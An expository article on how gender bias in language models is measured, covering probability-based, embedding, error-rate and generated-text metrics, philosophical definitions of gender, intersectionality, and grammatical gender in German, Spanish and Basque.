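# Defining gender before measuring gender bias in language models

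## How gender bias in language models is measured

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model's output treats or portrays people of different genders. Researchers have measured it since at least 2016, first in the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and more recently in chatbots and in models asked to approve or reject loan applications. They have not agreed on a single test, so each study chooses the text to give the model, a number to calculate from the result, and a way to tell which gender the text is about.

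*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 100%. After "The nurse said that", it might assign 30% to "she", 8% to "he" and almost nothing to "bicycle" (invented figures). To produce text, software picks one word from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities reflect the text the model was trained on, so a model that has mostly seen nurses paired with "she" will tend to continue with "she". BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in much of the older research, instead fills a blank anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides.

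A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, called the word's embedding. Training adjusts these lists until words with similar uses have similar numbers. Each list is also a position in space, so two words can be near each other or far apart.

Researchers who want a test to be repeatable usually publish it as a benchmark. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) splits a benchmark into a dataset and a metric, the rule that turns the model's responses into a score. Several metrics can be used with the same sentences, though people often talk about the dataset and metric as one thing.

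### Probabilities in a fill-in sentence

A template sentence is a sentence with slots, such as "[person] is a [job]". The researcher puts a job in one slot, leaves the other blank, and compares the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she". For one fill-in sentence in *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models* (2021), BERT gave "He" 43.5% and "She" 19.5%. The log-probability ratio expresses that gap as one number:

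$$\ln\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}=\ln\frac{0.435}{0.195}\approx 0.80$$

A log ratio of zero means "he" and "she" are equally likely. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so the log ratio is +1.10 if "he" is three times as likely as "she" and −1.10 if "she" is three times as likely as "he". Undoing the logarithm converts 0.80 back to a ratio of about 2.2 ($e^{0.80}\approx 2.2$), meaning "he" was about 2.2 times as likely as "she".

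The problem with this raw number is that "he" might be the more likely word in that position whatever the job. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, therefore run the model twice. For the sentence "He is a kindergarten teacher", an example from *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), the first run hides only "He" and records the probability of "he" in the gap, $p_{\text{target}}$. The second run also hides the job and records the new probability of "he", $p_{\text{prior}}$. The score for "he" is $\ln(p_{\text{target}}/p_{\text{prior}})$, and the bias is the score for "he" minus the score for "she".

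Suppose that in the BERT sentence above, hiding the job left "he" at 30% and "she" at 15% (these two figures are invented). Then

$$\ln\frac{0.435}{0.30}-\ln\frac{0.195}{0.15}\approx 0.37-0.26=0.11$$

and nearly all of the original 0.80 turns out to be a general lean towards "he", with the job contributing very little.

With this correction in place, Kurita and colleagues found that BERT associated 88.5% of a set of high-paying job titles more closely with "he" than with "she". It did the same for 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Since most traits of both kinds were associated with "he", the score probably still reflects something broader than stereotypes about particular traits.

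Most current models predict a word only from the text before it, so the blank moves to the end. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) gives a model the sentence "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." and takes the log ratio of the probabilities of "She" and "He" as the next word. It then subtracts the same ratio measured after "Someone was walking down the street", a baseline that serves roughly the same purpose as Kurita's second run. Across four models and 124 stereotyped concepts, including hardware stores, the mere presence of the concept in the scene moved the log ratio towards the stereotyped gender by 0.66 on average, close to a doubling of the odds. When the person shopped at the store instead of passing it, the shift was 0.81. The comparison works only on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, because models with that training give almost no probability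 to either pronoun at that point.

### Distances between embeddings

The oldest of these tests uses individual words rather than sentences. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used word embeddings to complete analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and had people judge the results. Ten judges marked the pair "midwife" and "doctor" as biased, and nine marked "sewing" and "carpentry".

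A later version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces the judges with arithmetic. For a name $t$, a list of career words $A$ and a list of family words $B$, it computes

$$s(t,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b)$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. If "Amy" averages 0.20 with the career words and 0.30 with the family words, her score is −0.10. The test then compares the average score of women's names with that of men's names.

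Kurita and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, an older collection with one fixed embedding per word, and found a large career and family effect of 1.81 standard deviations. On BERT, where a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it, WEAT gave 0.50, which chance could explain. Their own fill-in score gave 1.13 for the same association in BERT, so whether the model counted as biased depended on which of two reasonable-looking tests a researcher used. Orgad and Belinkov point out that even a clear WEAT result is hard to interpret, because it can show that men's names are nearer to "career" without showing that anyone using the system is worse off.

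### Error rates

When a task has right answers, researchers can count a system's mistakes separately for each gender. In the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," the system has to work out that "she" is the developer. Replacing "she" with "he" doesn't change the answer, so a system should do equally well on both versions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built the WinoBias benchmark from 3,160 sentences of this kind. They used US labour statistics to decide which of 40 occupations are stereotypically male or female. The three systems they tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100, when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

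In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used 397,340 online biographies to train and test classifiers that guess a person's occupation from the biography with its first sentence removed. They measured bias in each occupation as the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men. For surgeons, this is the share of women surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons, minus the same share for men. The gap tended to favour whichever gender dominated the occupation. Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

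A gap like this can compound an existing imbalance. If 30 of 100 surgeons are women, a classifier that recognises 80% of the women and 90% of the men will find 24 women and 63 men. A recruiter who relies on it will see a pool that is about 28% women instead of 30%.

### Generated text

The obvious way to measure gender bias in a chatbot is to have it generate text and then classify the output. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten recent models 40 phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and asked for a possible name, age and gender for the writer. They tested each phrase ten times on each model, in a new chat each time, and recorded whether the answer was a girl, a boy or a non-binary child. Two models attributed boyish phrases to girls more often than girlish phrases to boys, three did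 the reverse, and five showed no significant difference.

To measure bias in longer answers, researchers need a rule for classifying them. Chen and colleagues use keywords, and by their count, placing a female-associated concept near the subject raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Other studies use a second model to classify the answers, but critics cited in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) object that this model may add its own biases. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, group bias metrics by whether they use embeddings, probabilities or generated text. Newer studies have largely moved towards generated text, which is what users see.

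### Allocational and representational harm

A bias score matters because the behaviour it measures can harm people. Researchers generally separate two kinds of harm, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces to work by Solon Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans or medical care. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, or whether it acknowledges the group. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men is a standard example. Gallegos and colleagues also count the phrase "both genders", because it leaves out non-binary people.

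Representational and allocational harms can reinforce each other. For example, a stereotype about who makes a good surgeon can affect who gets hired as one. But the two require different evidence. Allocational harm appears in outcomes that researchers can count, at least in principle. Representational harm is harder to identify. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does in producing a sentence, such as stereotyping someone, from the effect on people in the world, and reserve "harm" for the effect. By that definition, most of the tests above measure the system's behaviour, and any harm has to be inferred from it.

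*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) comes closer to measuring allocation. The study uses yes/no questions about whether a person should get something, such as a loan, a transplant or a visa, and changes only the person's stated gender. Five of the six models tested gave women a slightly higher probability of the favourable answer than men. The difference was at most 1.5 percentage points on average, and changing the gender changed between 1% and 3.5% of final answers. But a small difference in probability can become a larger difference in answers when software uses only the top answer. When asked who wrote a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% over "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either.

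Whether the tilt towards women is "bias" also depends on how bias is defined. Havinga counts any answer that changes with gender alone as biased, in either direction. Gallegos and colleagues reserve "social bias" for disparities that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, so a tilt towards women needs further argument to qualify.

### What counts as a gender, and as evidence of one

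None of these tests measures gender directly. Before collecting data, the researchers had to decide which genders the study would include and which words would indicate each one.

| Study | Genders in the test | Evidence of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Male, female | "He", "she" and words such as "men" and "girls" |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Two | Pronouns in a biography |
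| Chen and colleagues | Female, male, with "neutral" for everything else | The next pronoun, or keywords in the answer |
| Bolzoni and Capraro | Girl, boy, non-binary | The gender the model names |
| Havinga (loan and visa decisions) | Female, male, non-binary | The gender stated in the question |

These choices can change the results. Bolzoni and Capraro score a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5. A model that answers "non-binary" ten times out of ten gets the same average as one that answers "girl" five times and "boy" five times. The coding also places non-binary halfway between girl and boy, which is a claim about what gender is. De-Arteaga and colleagues reason that people usually write their own professional biographies, so the pronouns are probably the ones they chose. They concede that sorting everyone into two groups "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions".

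Whether a test captures gender bias at all (its construct validity) depends partly on what should count as a gender and what should count as evidence of it. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, surveyed 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, about half of which did not define gender. They recommend that researchers state their definition of gender explicitly, ground it in theory, and select methods that fit it. Researchers who define gender at the start can also "check back" against the definition as they develop their methods.

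## What a study can mean by gender

A study can define gender in at least six ways: as a person's sex, a position in society, a person's own sense of who they are, a pattern of behaviour, a judgement that other people make, or an entry in an official record. A person's gender is often the same under all of these definitions, so researchers can do much of a study without choosing between them. But it can differ from one definition to another for trans, nonbinary and intersex people and, less obviously, for the invented people in test sentences.

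According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, until the 1960s "gender" often referred to masculine and feminine words, such as *le* and *la* in French. The psychologist Robert Stoller then used "sex" for biological traits and "gender" for how feminine or masculine a person was. Feminist writers took up the distinction because it helped them argue that society rather than biology produced many of the differences between women and men. They were opposing claims like that of Geddes and Thompson, who argued in 1889 that women's metabolism made them passive and uninterested in politics, and that giving them political rights was therefore pointless.

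### The folk model

Many people treat gender and sex as the same thing without thinking of this as a definition. In 2018, in research on how software handles gender, Os Keyes described this folk model, in which there are two genders, nobody moves from one to the other, and the body shows which one a person is. Devinney and colleagues consider all three claims false. They point to intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the usual description of either sex, to trans and nonbinary people, and to cultures that recognise more than two genders. They add that people do not in practice use anatomy to decide someone else's gender. A reader who uses "gender" to mean sex could dismiss the point about trans people, but not the point about anatomy, since strangers rarely see each other's anatomy.

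Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, found the folk model in Bolukbasi's work on analogies. Bolukbasi's team wanted to remove the association of "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". But they judged the association of "he" with "prostate cancer" and "she" with "ovarian cancer" appropriate and made sure to keep it. Their standard for an unbiased system thus included a link between pronouns and organs, which gives the wrong answer for a trans man who has ovaries.

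Researchers can choose to classify people by sex without relying on the folk model. In a study of whether a medical chatbot recognises the symptoms of ovarian cancer, sex is probably the right variable. The researchers can say so, name the bodily traits they mean, take those traits from a medical history instead of a pronoun, and warn that their results do not cover how the chatbot addresses trans patients. Readers can then see the decision and may disagree with it. Researchers who rely on the folk model treat "she" as evidence of ovaries without having decided to.

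### Sex

Sex covers several traits that usually occur together, including chromosomes, ovaries or testes, genitals and hormone levels. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling estimated that 1.7% of people have some other combination. A study therefore has to say which trait decides whether someone is female or male, though the estimate doesn't imply that 1.7% of people are neither. Sports officials barred the athlete Maria Patiño from women's events because she had XY chromosomes, although she had female genitalia and had always considered herself female. She fought the decision and won. The philosopher Alison Stone would avoid choosing one trait by requiring only that a person have enough of the traits that tend to occur together, which makes sex a matter of degree.

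Whether anyone can change category also depends on the criterion, because hormone treatment changes hormone levels but not chromosomes. There are usually two categories, and the researchers decide how to handle people who fit neither.

A text gives evidence of a person's sex when it mentions the body, such as a pregnancy or a prostate examination. Researchers who classify by sex can test whether a system gives females worse medical advice or penalises pregnancy. But they will count a trans woman as male, so their definition doesn't make it an error for a chatbot to call her "he". Hafner and colleagues add that tying womanhood to the body can also harm women who are not trans, such as those who cannot or do not want to become pregnant.

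### Does "woman" mean "adult human female"?

Bias studies tend to use "female" and "woman" interchangeably. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Byrne (2020), in *Are women adult human females?*, argues that women are adult human females, which makes "woman" a biological category like "vertebrate" rather than a social one like "firefighter".

Of Byrne's six considerations, he thinks the comparison with other animals may be the most compelling. English has "doe", "hen" and "mare" for adult females of other species, and nobody thinks that "doe" refers to a social role. It would be astonishing if English had no such word for humans, and "woman" is the only candidate. Dictionaries also define "woman" as an adult human female. Byrne admits that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because dictionaries mix definitions with useful facts. For example, some nineteenth-century dictionaries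 defined a soldier as a man engaged in military service. Still, if "woman" referred to a social category, it would be odd for lexicographers to miss that completely.

Three of the other considerations rest on particular cases. Mitochondrial Eve is the most recent common ancestor of all living humans through the female line. Scientists know almost nothing about her life except that she was an adult human female, which seems to be enough to know that she was a woman. Similarly, anyone who learns that a newborn is female knows that the baby is a girl, without knowing anything about the society she will grow up in. Swapping social roles does not seem to swap the categories. In a 2010 French short film, males push the prams and females harass them in the street, and viewers still describe the harassed characters as men. The writer Norah Vincent went undercover as a man for a book and, in Byrne's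 view, remained a woman throughout. Byrne's final consideration is that people often use "female" interchangeably with "woman" or "girl". The trans writer Julia Serano does this when describing a childhood wish to be a girl.

The usual objections concern intersex and trans people. To test the objection about intersex people, Byrne imagines a condition in which people have no sex chromosomes and no ovaries or testes but look and behave like females. Byrne would call them women and admit them to women's spaces, but argues that it can be right to treat someone who is not a woman as one, just as it can be right to treat a child as an adult. If their biology does make them women, then "woman" is still a biological category, though a more complicated one.

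The objection from trans people depends on the premise that trans women are women. Byrne complains that philosophers assume this without arguing for it, and quotes trans women who disagree with one another about it. The objection also depends on the premise that trans women are not female, which some trans women deny.

Dembroff, in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, replies that Byrne assumes "woman" has a single relevant meaning when people plainly use it in several ways. Byrne cites the *New York Times* for correct uses of the word, but Dembroff notes that the same newspaper reported in 2019 that nearly all of the 22 or more transgender people killed that year were Black women. Dembroff also doubts that anyone can learn what gender is from the meaning of a word. Two people can agree on every fact about octopuses and still argue about whether an octopus is a person, because they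 disagree about how to treat octopuses. Arguments about who is a woman may often be similar. Dembroff also questions the line between biological and social categories. Biologists sort some social animals into workers, soldiers and queens partly by what they do for the group, so a category can be both biological and social.

Byrne maintains in *Gender Muddle* (2021) that Dembroff's criticisms "fail without exception". Heartsilver argues in *Deflating Byrne's “Are Women Adult Human Females?”* (2021) that Byrne has given no reason to doubt that trans women are women, and Byrne responds in *The Female of the Species* (2022). Arvan thinks, in *Trans Women, Cis Women, Alien Women, and Robot Women Are Women*, that simple counterexamples refute Byrne's thesis that women are adult human females, since women need not even be human.

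A study can classify by sex without settling what gender is. Even Dembroff allows that a category defined only by reproductive features can exist alongside one that depends on how people treat each other. Researchers who call their groups "female" and "male", and use those words only for sex, don't need a definition of gender. But they take a position on what gender is when they present a finding about females as a finding about women. They also risk misreading their data if they collect thousands of sentences containing "woman" and assume that every writer meant the same thing by it.

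### Social position

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, is not trying to capture what people ordinarily mean by "woman". Haslanger asks what concept would be most useful for identifying and fighting injustice, and proposes that a person is a woman if and only if:

1. people regularly, and for the most part, observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
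2. the dominant ideology of her society treats those features as a reason for her to occupy positions that are in fact subordinate; and
3. these two facts play a part in her being systematically subordinate in some respect.

The definition of a man replaces "female" with "male" and "subordinate" with "privileged". Because the bodily features can be imaginary, someone without a female body can be a woman. Haslanger accepts the consequence that a female whom society does not subordinate is not a woman. On this view, part of feminism's aim is a future with no women, although there would still be females.

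A person's position can also vary between settings, so Haslanger separately defines what it means to "function as" a woman or man in a given context. When police single out a Black man for violence because he is Black and male, being male does not advantage him, so he does not function as a man in that encounter. He does not function as a woman either, because nobody has taken him to be female. Men and women are the two hierarchical genders in this account, but a broader definition of gender allows other genders. For example, pregnant people could be a gender in a society that gave them a distinct position because of their bodies.

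To give evidence of social position, a text would have to show how people see someone's body and how they treat the person as a result. A novel might show this over several chapters, but the sentence "Maria is a nurse" does not. The definition suits research on unequal treatment. A result in women's favour on one task, such as the small one Havinga found in loan and visa questions, would not contradict it, because Haslanger allows that someone can be subordinate in one respect and privileged in others. However, researchers who adopt this definition cannot discover that women are disadvantaged in society, because they have already made this part of the word's meaning. They can only discover whether a language model adds to the disadvantage.

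Haslanger says other purposes may call for other definitions, and offers to use different words if someone else insists on keeping "man" and "woman". Byrne sees no conflict with this kind of proposal, since it is about what "woman" should mean, but doubts the change would last because people would soon need another word for adult human females.

### Gender identity

Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects that Haslanger's definition leaves out many trans women. Jenkins imagines four situations that a trans woman might be in:

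- She does not present herself as a woman, and people take her for a man.
- She presents herself as a woman, but people see her as a man who is pretending.
- People accept her as a woman because they believe that she has female bodily features.
- People accept her as a woman whatever they believe about her body, which Jenkins says is very common in trans communities.

A trans woman can function as a woman in Haslanger's sense only when people accept her as a woman because of the body they presume she has, and only if this also subordinates her. Many trans women are in that situation only some of the time or never.

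One defence is that Haslanger describes an oppressive system without endorsing it, and that excluding trans women is part of what is wrong with the system. Jenkins thinks this would be a good answer if social position were one of several equal senses of "woman". But Haslanger treats social position as the central sense and gender identity as secondary, so many trans women would be women only in a secondary sense. Rewriting the definition in terms of the identity people presume someone to have does not help, because it still excludes a trans woman who keeps her identity private. The objection depends on the premise that trans women are women and trans men are men. Jenkins states this premise openly but does not argue for it, so the objection will not persuade a reader who shares Byrne's view.

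Jenkins's solution is to keep a shortened version of Haslanger's definition, call it "gender as class", and give gender identity equal standing. Gender identity usually means the gender a person understands themselves to have. Jenkins makes it more precise with the image of an internal map. Someone has a female gender identity if her map is "formed to guide someone classed as a woman" through the circumstances such people typically face. She need not obey the norms for women, but she experiences them as applying to her. For example, a woman who is happy with her hairy legs still knows that she is breaking a rule that doesn't apply to men.

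A map can also be mixed, change over time, or fit neither women nor men, so there is no fixed number of identities. Jenkins uses employment to show why both concepts are needed. An employer who pays women less discriminates against people he sees as women, whatever their identity. A woman who does not apply for a leadership post because she has absorbed a stereotype about women is responding to how she sees herself, even if her employer does not see her as a woman. Researchers also need identity to recognize misgendering (referring to someone with language that does not match their gender) as a mistake. But if they record only identity, they will struggle to explain why an employer who never asked about it treated two applicants differently.

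The best evidence of identity in a text is a first-person statement such as "I'm nonbinary", but even this is not quite what Jenkins means by gender identity. Jenkins describes a person who considers herself a woman but whose idea of femininity consists entirely of private rules, such as always wearing green socks. She would call herself a woman in a survey, but by Jenkins's definition she does not have a female gender identity, because her rules have no connection to any actual norms for women. Cases like hers must be very rare, but researchers who use surveys are measuring self-description and should say so. Bogardus thinks the problem is deeper, because being a woman, whatever that means, is different from identifying as one, and so no new definition will include exactly the people who identify as women. Kirk-Giannini instead proposes that if a person has a gender identity, it determines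 their gender, and otherwise their social position does.

### Gender as something people do

Judith Butler's *Gender Trouble* (1990) presents the theory of gender performativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butler holds that repeatedly walking, dressing and sitting in a feminine way is what makes someone a woman, and that the repetition creates the illusion of a stable gender underneath. This reverses the common view that she acts this way because she is a woman. The theory does not mean that people can change their gender at will. Others punish those who get the pattern "wrong", for example with insults or discrimination.

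The sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman had made a related argument in "Doing Gender" (1987). They described gender as something people accomplish in everyday interaction, always aware that others may hold them to account for how well they behave as women or men. They emphasized face-to-face conduct, while Butler is more concerned with how language and power make certain genders seem natural.

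In either version, there is no fixed list of gender categories, a person's gender can change as the acts change, and the same act can mean something different in another time or place. Speaking is one of these acts. In Butler's view, a doctor who announces "It's a girl" both describes the baby and begins to make the child a girl. People also perform gender when they introduce themselves with a name and pronouns.

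Devinney and colleagues favour performativity for research on language models. It suits this research because it treats text as helping to produce gender, while the other definitions treat text as evidence of a gender that exists elsewhere. Devinney and colleagues add that the text used to train a model does not show how any one person performs gender, but does show how a society produces its gendered categories. A researcher can examine which kinds of people the model's output presents as normal and which it leaves out, as some recent audits do. Hafner and colleagues connect this approach with Butler's idea that language limits which genders people can imagine. Performativity is much less convenient for measuring a gap in error rates or loan approvals, because the researcher needs two or more groups to compare and the theory does not supply them.

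Butler also warns against defining "woman" at all, arguing that every definition becomes a standard that some women fail to meet. Haslanger answers that any inquiry has to treat some facts as more important than others, so the question is whether leaving certain people out conflicts with the inquiry's purpose.

### Attributed and recorded gender

Attributed gender is the gender that an observer ascribes to someone. Jenkins traces the idea to Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna's 1978 work and distinguishes it from gender as class, which also includes the social consequences of the observer's judgement. An observer who is wrong about everything else has still attributed a gender. Observers can disagree or change their minds, and the number of categories depends on how many they have in mind.

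*Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the gender that people perceive in robots, chatbots and other artificial characters. These characters have no sexed bodies or gender identities, so researchers can study only how people perceive them. Faces, voices, names and pronouns can all act as cues, but the same cues can lead to different judgements. For example, people may see the robot Pepper as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West. In a third of the studies, researchers varied a character's gender and assumed that people would perceive it as intended, without measuring whether they did.

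A text can contain a lot of evidence for attributed gender, because anything that influences a reader's judgment of someone's gender counts. This definition suits research on stereotyping, where a system treats someone according to the gender it attributes to them. To identify misgendering, researchers also need to know the person's gender identity.

An official record is also a judgement by someone else, but it has legal force. The philosopher Ásta argues that even sex is a status of this kind, which the authorities confer by recording "female" or "male" in a document, based on the opinion of doctors who are trying to track bodily characteristics. A study can use the record without accepting that theory. A person's category is then whatever the document records, the law determines whether and how they can change it, and the options on the form determine how many categories there are. According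 to Seaborn and colleagues, Canada was the first country to include Two-Spirit in formal documents such as its census. The term covers identities in Indigenous communities that involve gender, sex, sexual orientation and culture together.

In a text, evidence of officially recorded gender would be a quoted document or a database field. Such records are useful for studying systems that check identity papers or decide on benefits, where a mismatch between a person and a document can itself cause harm. Researchers can learn nothing from them about people whose gender is not an option on the form, and a field labelled "gender" may in practice contain sex assigned at birth.

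### Three test cases

The choice of definition matters most for people whom the definitions classify differently. Barnes opens *The Metaphysics of Gender* with two such people. Ama is female and genderqueer, and identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Ben is a trans man who has some female anatomy and whom most people take to be male. The cases below are similar, but they also include a fictional character because many bias tests use invented people.

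A trans man who gives birth is female by sex, and if Byrne is right he is also a woman. By identity he is a man. His social position may change within a day if he goes from colleagues who see him as male and give him the advantages of being male to a hospital where staff see him as female and may take him less seriously as a result. Haslanger would classify him by how people mostly see and treat him. In performative terms, he may have spent years living as a man, and giving birth does not undo this, although people around him may treat it as a failure to be a man. Someone who reads "Sam gave birth on Tuesday" will probably assume he is a woman, while someone who reads "Sam shaved his beard" will not.

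A nonbinary person who uses "she" is still nonbinary, and the pronoun does not reveal her sex. But a reader who sees only "she" will probably assume she is a woman, and most software will probably label her as one. If people generally take her to be female and she is worse off because of it, she is a woman in Haslanger's sense, even though she would not call herself one. In performative terms, using "she" is one act among many, and some of the others may suggest a different gender. Her passport may list her as female or male only because it offers no other option.

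A fictional character might appear only in the sentence "Maria locked the shop and went home". Maria has no body beyond what the text mentions, no sense of self, no legal record and no treatment by others. Readers will still attribute a gender to her from her name, and they attribute gender on much weaker evidence too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which parents reading picture books to their children labelled the overwhelming majority of gender-neutral characters masculine. Performativity also applies here, but to the writer's choice of name rather than to anything Maria does.

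| Definition | Trans man who gives birth | Nonbinary person who uses "she" | "Maria", known only by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Unknown | Unknown |
| Social position | Depends on how people see and treat him | Woman, if people take her to be female and she is subordinate for it | Unknown |
| Gender identity | Man | Nonbinary | Unknown |
| Performativity | Man, if he lives as one, though others may contest it | No fixed category | The name adds to what counts as feminine |
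| Attributed gender | Depends on the observer and the cues | Probably woman | Probably woman or girl |
| Legal record | Whatever his documents contain | Whatever her documents contain | None |

Many of the tests in the previous section use people like Maria. When a researcher puts a woman's name into a template and compares the result with that for a man's name, the only gender in the experiment is the one that readers or the model attribute to the name. The result can be good evidence about stereotypes, but it is evidence about how the model treats people of a particular sex or identity only if the researcher can show that sex or identity correlates with the name.

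### Intersectionality

All six definitions can be used to sort people into groups, and a bias score then compares the groups as if each were fairly uniform. Intersectionality, a framework associated with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, gives a reason to doubt that they are. Seaborn and colleagues describe it as the view that gender combines with race, age, disability and other characteristics to produce "irreducible" experiences. For example, what Black women face is not the sum of what women face and what Black people face.

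The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman made a similar case against feminist theories that looked for something all women share. Spelman argued that white middle-class writers too often took their own situation for that of women in general. The standard example is Betty Friedan's advice in 1963 that women should find work outside the home, when many poorer women and women of colour already had jobs. Stereotypes also differ between groups of women. During slavery in the United States, white Americans portrayed Black women as always sexually available and white women as pure. A test for a single stereotype of women could find the wrong one, or find two that cancel out.

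Age matters too. Jenkins mentions employers who will not hire women of childbearing age for demanding jobs because they might become pregnant. A woman of 60 does not face that prejudice, though she may well face others.

The philosopher Mari Mikkola replies to Spelman that these examples refute particular accounts of what women share, but leave open whether some other account is right. Haslanger tries to give such an account. On her definition, all women are subordinated on the basis of their assumed sex, but the form this takes can vary with race, class and culture. Haslanger admits that the definition covers this variation by being very abstract. It gives researchers a pattern to look for, but does not specify what the pattern will look like for a particular group of women.

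A small example with invented figures shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model recommends equal numbers of equally qualified applicants from four groups at these rates:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can show no gap in separate tests for gender bias and racial bias and still recommend white women one and a half times as often as Black women. Changing the definition of gender from sex to identity would not reveal this difference. Researchers would need to record race as well as gender, and to have enough people in each combination to tell a real difference from chance. If they cannot do this, they can at least say which women their data describe. For example, results from a study of names common among white Americans born in the 1990s apply to those names, and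 extending them to women in general would take further evidence.

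## What pronouns, names and word lists reveal about gender

Researchers who have settled on a definition of gender still need something in the text that indicates a person's gender. They call this a proxy, and it is usually a word. But words have genders of their own, which can differ from the gender of the person they refer to.

### Four kinds of gender

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) separates four things that bias studies often treat as one. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of the words around them. In Spanish, *luna* (moon) is feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine, so they take different articles and adjective forms, although the moon has no gender by any of the definitions in the previous section.

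Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs", even when the word refers to no particular person. For example, "son" takes the pronoun "his" in "Every son loves his parents".

Referential gender arises when someone uses a gendered word to refer to a particular person. In English this word is usually a pronoun, but it can also be a noun. For example, "policeman" has referential gender when it refers to a particular man, but not in "every policeman needs to hold others accountable".

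Cao and Daumé use "social gender" for the roles and traits that a society imposes on people as feminine or masculine. Because of social gender, many listeners assume that the cousin in "My cousin is a librarian" is a woman, though neither noun is gendered. Most of the definitions in the previous section are attempts to say what a person's social gender consists of.

A person's referential gender can differ from their social gender. For example, some men who perform in drag are called "she" on stage and "he" at home. A newspaper that misgenders someone also creates a mismatch, but without that person's consent.

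The linguist Lauren Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, divides gender slightly differently, into grammatical gender, the gender a person actually has, and "conceptual gender", the gender an observer uses to classify someone. Ackerman argues that English pronouns depend mainly on conceptual gender. For example, "The cowgirl left his lasso in the kitchen" sounds wrong if the scene is a farmhouse but fine if it is a Halloween party. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the reader's picture of the person. If Ackerman is right, an English pronoun is primarily evidence of what the writer takes someone's gender to be, which is close to what the previous section called attributed gender.

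### German, Spanish and Basque

English speakers can easily overlook these distinctions because English nouns have little or no grammatical gender. German has two ordinary words for a human being, *die Person* (feminine) and *der Mensch* (masculine), and both can refer to anyone. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) used these words in German prompts that asked eight models to describe a person and gave no hint of the person's gender. The invented person's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in 53% to 80% of the outputs, depending on the model. If the prompts used the two nouns equally often, a model that ignored grammar would have matched half the time. The 53% came from Claude 3 Haiku, which made 93% of its people women and so could rarely match the masculine noun.

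A researcher who translates "Describe a person" into German with *die Person* might find that a model's answers lean towards women partly because the noun is grammatically feminine. German speakers can also use the masculine form of a job title for someone of any gender, so a masculine title in an answer does not prove that the model described a man.

A sentence can mark both a noun's grammatical gender and the gender of the person it refers to. The Russian word for doctor, *vrach*, is grammatically masculine. In *zubnoj vrach prishla* ("the dentist has come", said of a woman), the adjective is masculine to match the noun, and the verb is feminine to match the dentist.

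Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns do not mark gender. It does have lexical gender, in words such as *izeba* (aunt), and names that people associate with women or men, such as Ane and Aitor. Tests that swap "he" and "she" do not work in Basque. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) translated an English test set of this kind into Basque, and sentences that had differed only in their pronoun became identical.

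Murillo and colleagues used machine translation to turn Basque sentences about workers into Spanish and French, where the translator usually has to choose a gender. They identified that choice from the article or the ending of the noun. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the Spanish translations used the masculine for housekeepers about 24 times as often as that figure would predict, or roughly 85% of the time.

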